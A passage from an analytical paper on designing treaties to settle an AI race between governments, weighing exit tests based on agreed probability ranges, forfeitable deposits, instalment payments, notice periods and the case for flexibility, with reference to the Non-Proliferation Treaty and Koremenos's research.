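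Known accuracy makes the parties more predictable, but it doesn't guarantee that the settlement will last. In this example, nearly half of all reports would be unfavourable. Trial inspections could also teach a would-be cheat what the inspectors miss. Since people in Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment mostly ignored messages of doubtful accuracy, the danger this term addresses may be smaller than the theory implies.

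The same approach could improve the incident channel with little effort. If the two governments agreed in advance what counts as an incident and what evidence an alert must include, each would have fewer explanations to consider when an alert arrived.

### An agreed range and a test for leaving

Yan would allow only methods that reproduce the updated range, to stop analysts from redrawing their range after accurate news. The parties could go further by writing a range and the rule for updating it into the agreement when they sign. For a guaranteed share, that rule should be full Bayesian updating.

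The parties would then have a reason to bargain over the range. In the equal-share example, the party's lowest estimate of its chance of winning after good news is 0.4. If it persuaded its partner to accept 0.51 as the lowest, every estimate would favour leaving after good news, and the party could leave without having asked for an exit. The range might also be wrong, or reveal more about a government's intelligence than the government wanted.

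The agreement would therefore need a way to correct the range. Negotiators could copy the draft treaty's procedure for changing its technical limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. Each government on the council has a veto.

With an agreed range of estimates, the agreement could also include an exit test modelled on Bewley's status quo rule, under which a party may leave only if every estimate in the range favours leaving. With full Bayesian updating, the test would also cover settlements with uncertain payments, including the three-outcome one. The agreement must bar parties from dropping estimates that predicted the news badly. Otherwise a party that uses maximum likelihood updating could discard its pessimistic estimates after good news and pass the test easily.

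Existing treaties usually let the party that wants to withdraw judge whether withdrawal is justified. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A test based on an agreed range would at least let a partner check the claim.

Under this test, however, a single pessimistic estimate out of a hundred could keep a party in a bad agreement, and if the range of estimates is wide enough, no evidence would ever justify leaving. Cheating by a partner should therefore be a separate ground for exit. A government could also fail the test and still leave, although other states would then more easily see its departure as a breach.

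### Deposits, instalments and notice

A deposit that a party forfeits by leaving works even if the parties' beliefs differ. Like any exit penalty, it must be larger than what the party would gain by leaving after learning who is ahead. The table shows this gain for the four running examples.

| Settlement | Full Bayesian | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | none | 0.30 |
| Three-outcome | 0.02 | none |
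| Existing-method | none | 0.11 |
| Unreliable report | 0.16 | none |

A negotiator who did not know which of the two rules a party followed could cover all four cases with a deposit worth slightly more than 0.30. That is a large deposit, 60 percent of the value of the half share, and it is hard to think of a third party that two great powers would both trust to hold it.

Paying the share in instalments has a similar effect, because a party that leaves gives up the remaining payments. But if too much is paid early, the remaining payments may be too small to keep the party in. Suppose the party in the equal-share example has already received half of its share when the good news arrives, and could still win the whole prize by racing. It keeps that half whether it stays or leaves. Staying is worth another 0.25, while racing is worth at least 0.4 under every prior, so even a party that uses full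 Bayesian updating would leave. To keep it in, the partner could pay no more than 0.1 before the news, but the party might then worry that its partner would never pay the rest.

A notice period gives the abandoned partner time to resume its own work. In the equal-share example, the notice period would have to cut the leader's chance of winning from 0.8 to below 0.5 to remove the temptation to leave for a party that uses maximum likelihood updating. Notice does little good if the leader has already prepared in secret. Scher and colleagues recognise that a state with existing chips might build superintelligence quickly after deciding to defy the treaty. Building it might take a decade or more if governments decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using present-day AI.

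Giving notice could also be dangerous, because a partner would learn that its position was about to get much worse. In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks when it faces a large drop like this.

### The case against a rigid deal

Most of these terms make leaving harder, which may discourage a party from signing. A party with a single prior would want something in return for giving up a planned exit. An ambiguity-averse party that foresees its own reversal has more reason to accept. In the equal-share example, though, such a party would give up at most 0.03 to be bound if it uses maximum likelihood updating. It would therefore refuse a deposit of 0.30 if it thought the chance of losing the deposit through a mistaken finding was above 10 percent.

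The leader may break a rigid deal that is slightly too weak, even though a small concession would have kept it in. Suppose the deposit is worth only 0.2. After good news, a party that uses maximum likelihood updating values leaving at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it breaks a deal that gives it at most 0.5. If the terms allowed its share to rise to slightly over 0.6, it would stay. Its partner would keep almost 0.4, about twice what it could expect from the race under p2, the prior that the leader now uses. A deposit and an adjustable share can together preserve a deal where either alone would fail or require a much larger deposit or concession.

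Research on treaties supports some flexibility. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos modelled states that do not know how an agreement will divide the gains but learn from experience. The greater this uncertainty, the more they benefit from a limited term followed by renegotiation. Flexibility is less useful if outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the states then learn little about how it is working. Her main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members adopted it for 25 years and extended it indefinitely in 1995. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she examined a random sample of about 150 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that states facing more uncertainty were more likely to limit an agreement's duration.

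This evidence is more about which agreements states sign than whether they keep them. An AI race also differs from Koremenos's model, in which renegotiation helps states that discover an unfair division but still need one another. If one side has a permanent lead by the time the term ends, it has no reason to renew an equal split, and the settlement expires just when the other side needs the insurance it provides.

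A possible compromise is to fix the shares, or the formula for adjusting them, for as long as the race could still be decided, and to renegotiate the technical limits regularly. Those limits can't stay fixed because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that needs 16 chips today would need fewer than two in two years, and less than one in three. Their ban on research is meant to slow this trend, but they concede that a single innovation could bring two years' progress at once, with little warning.
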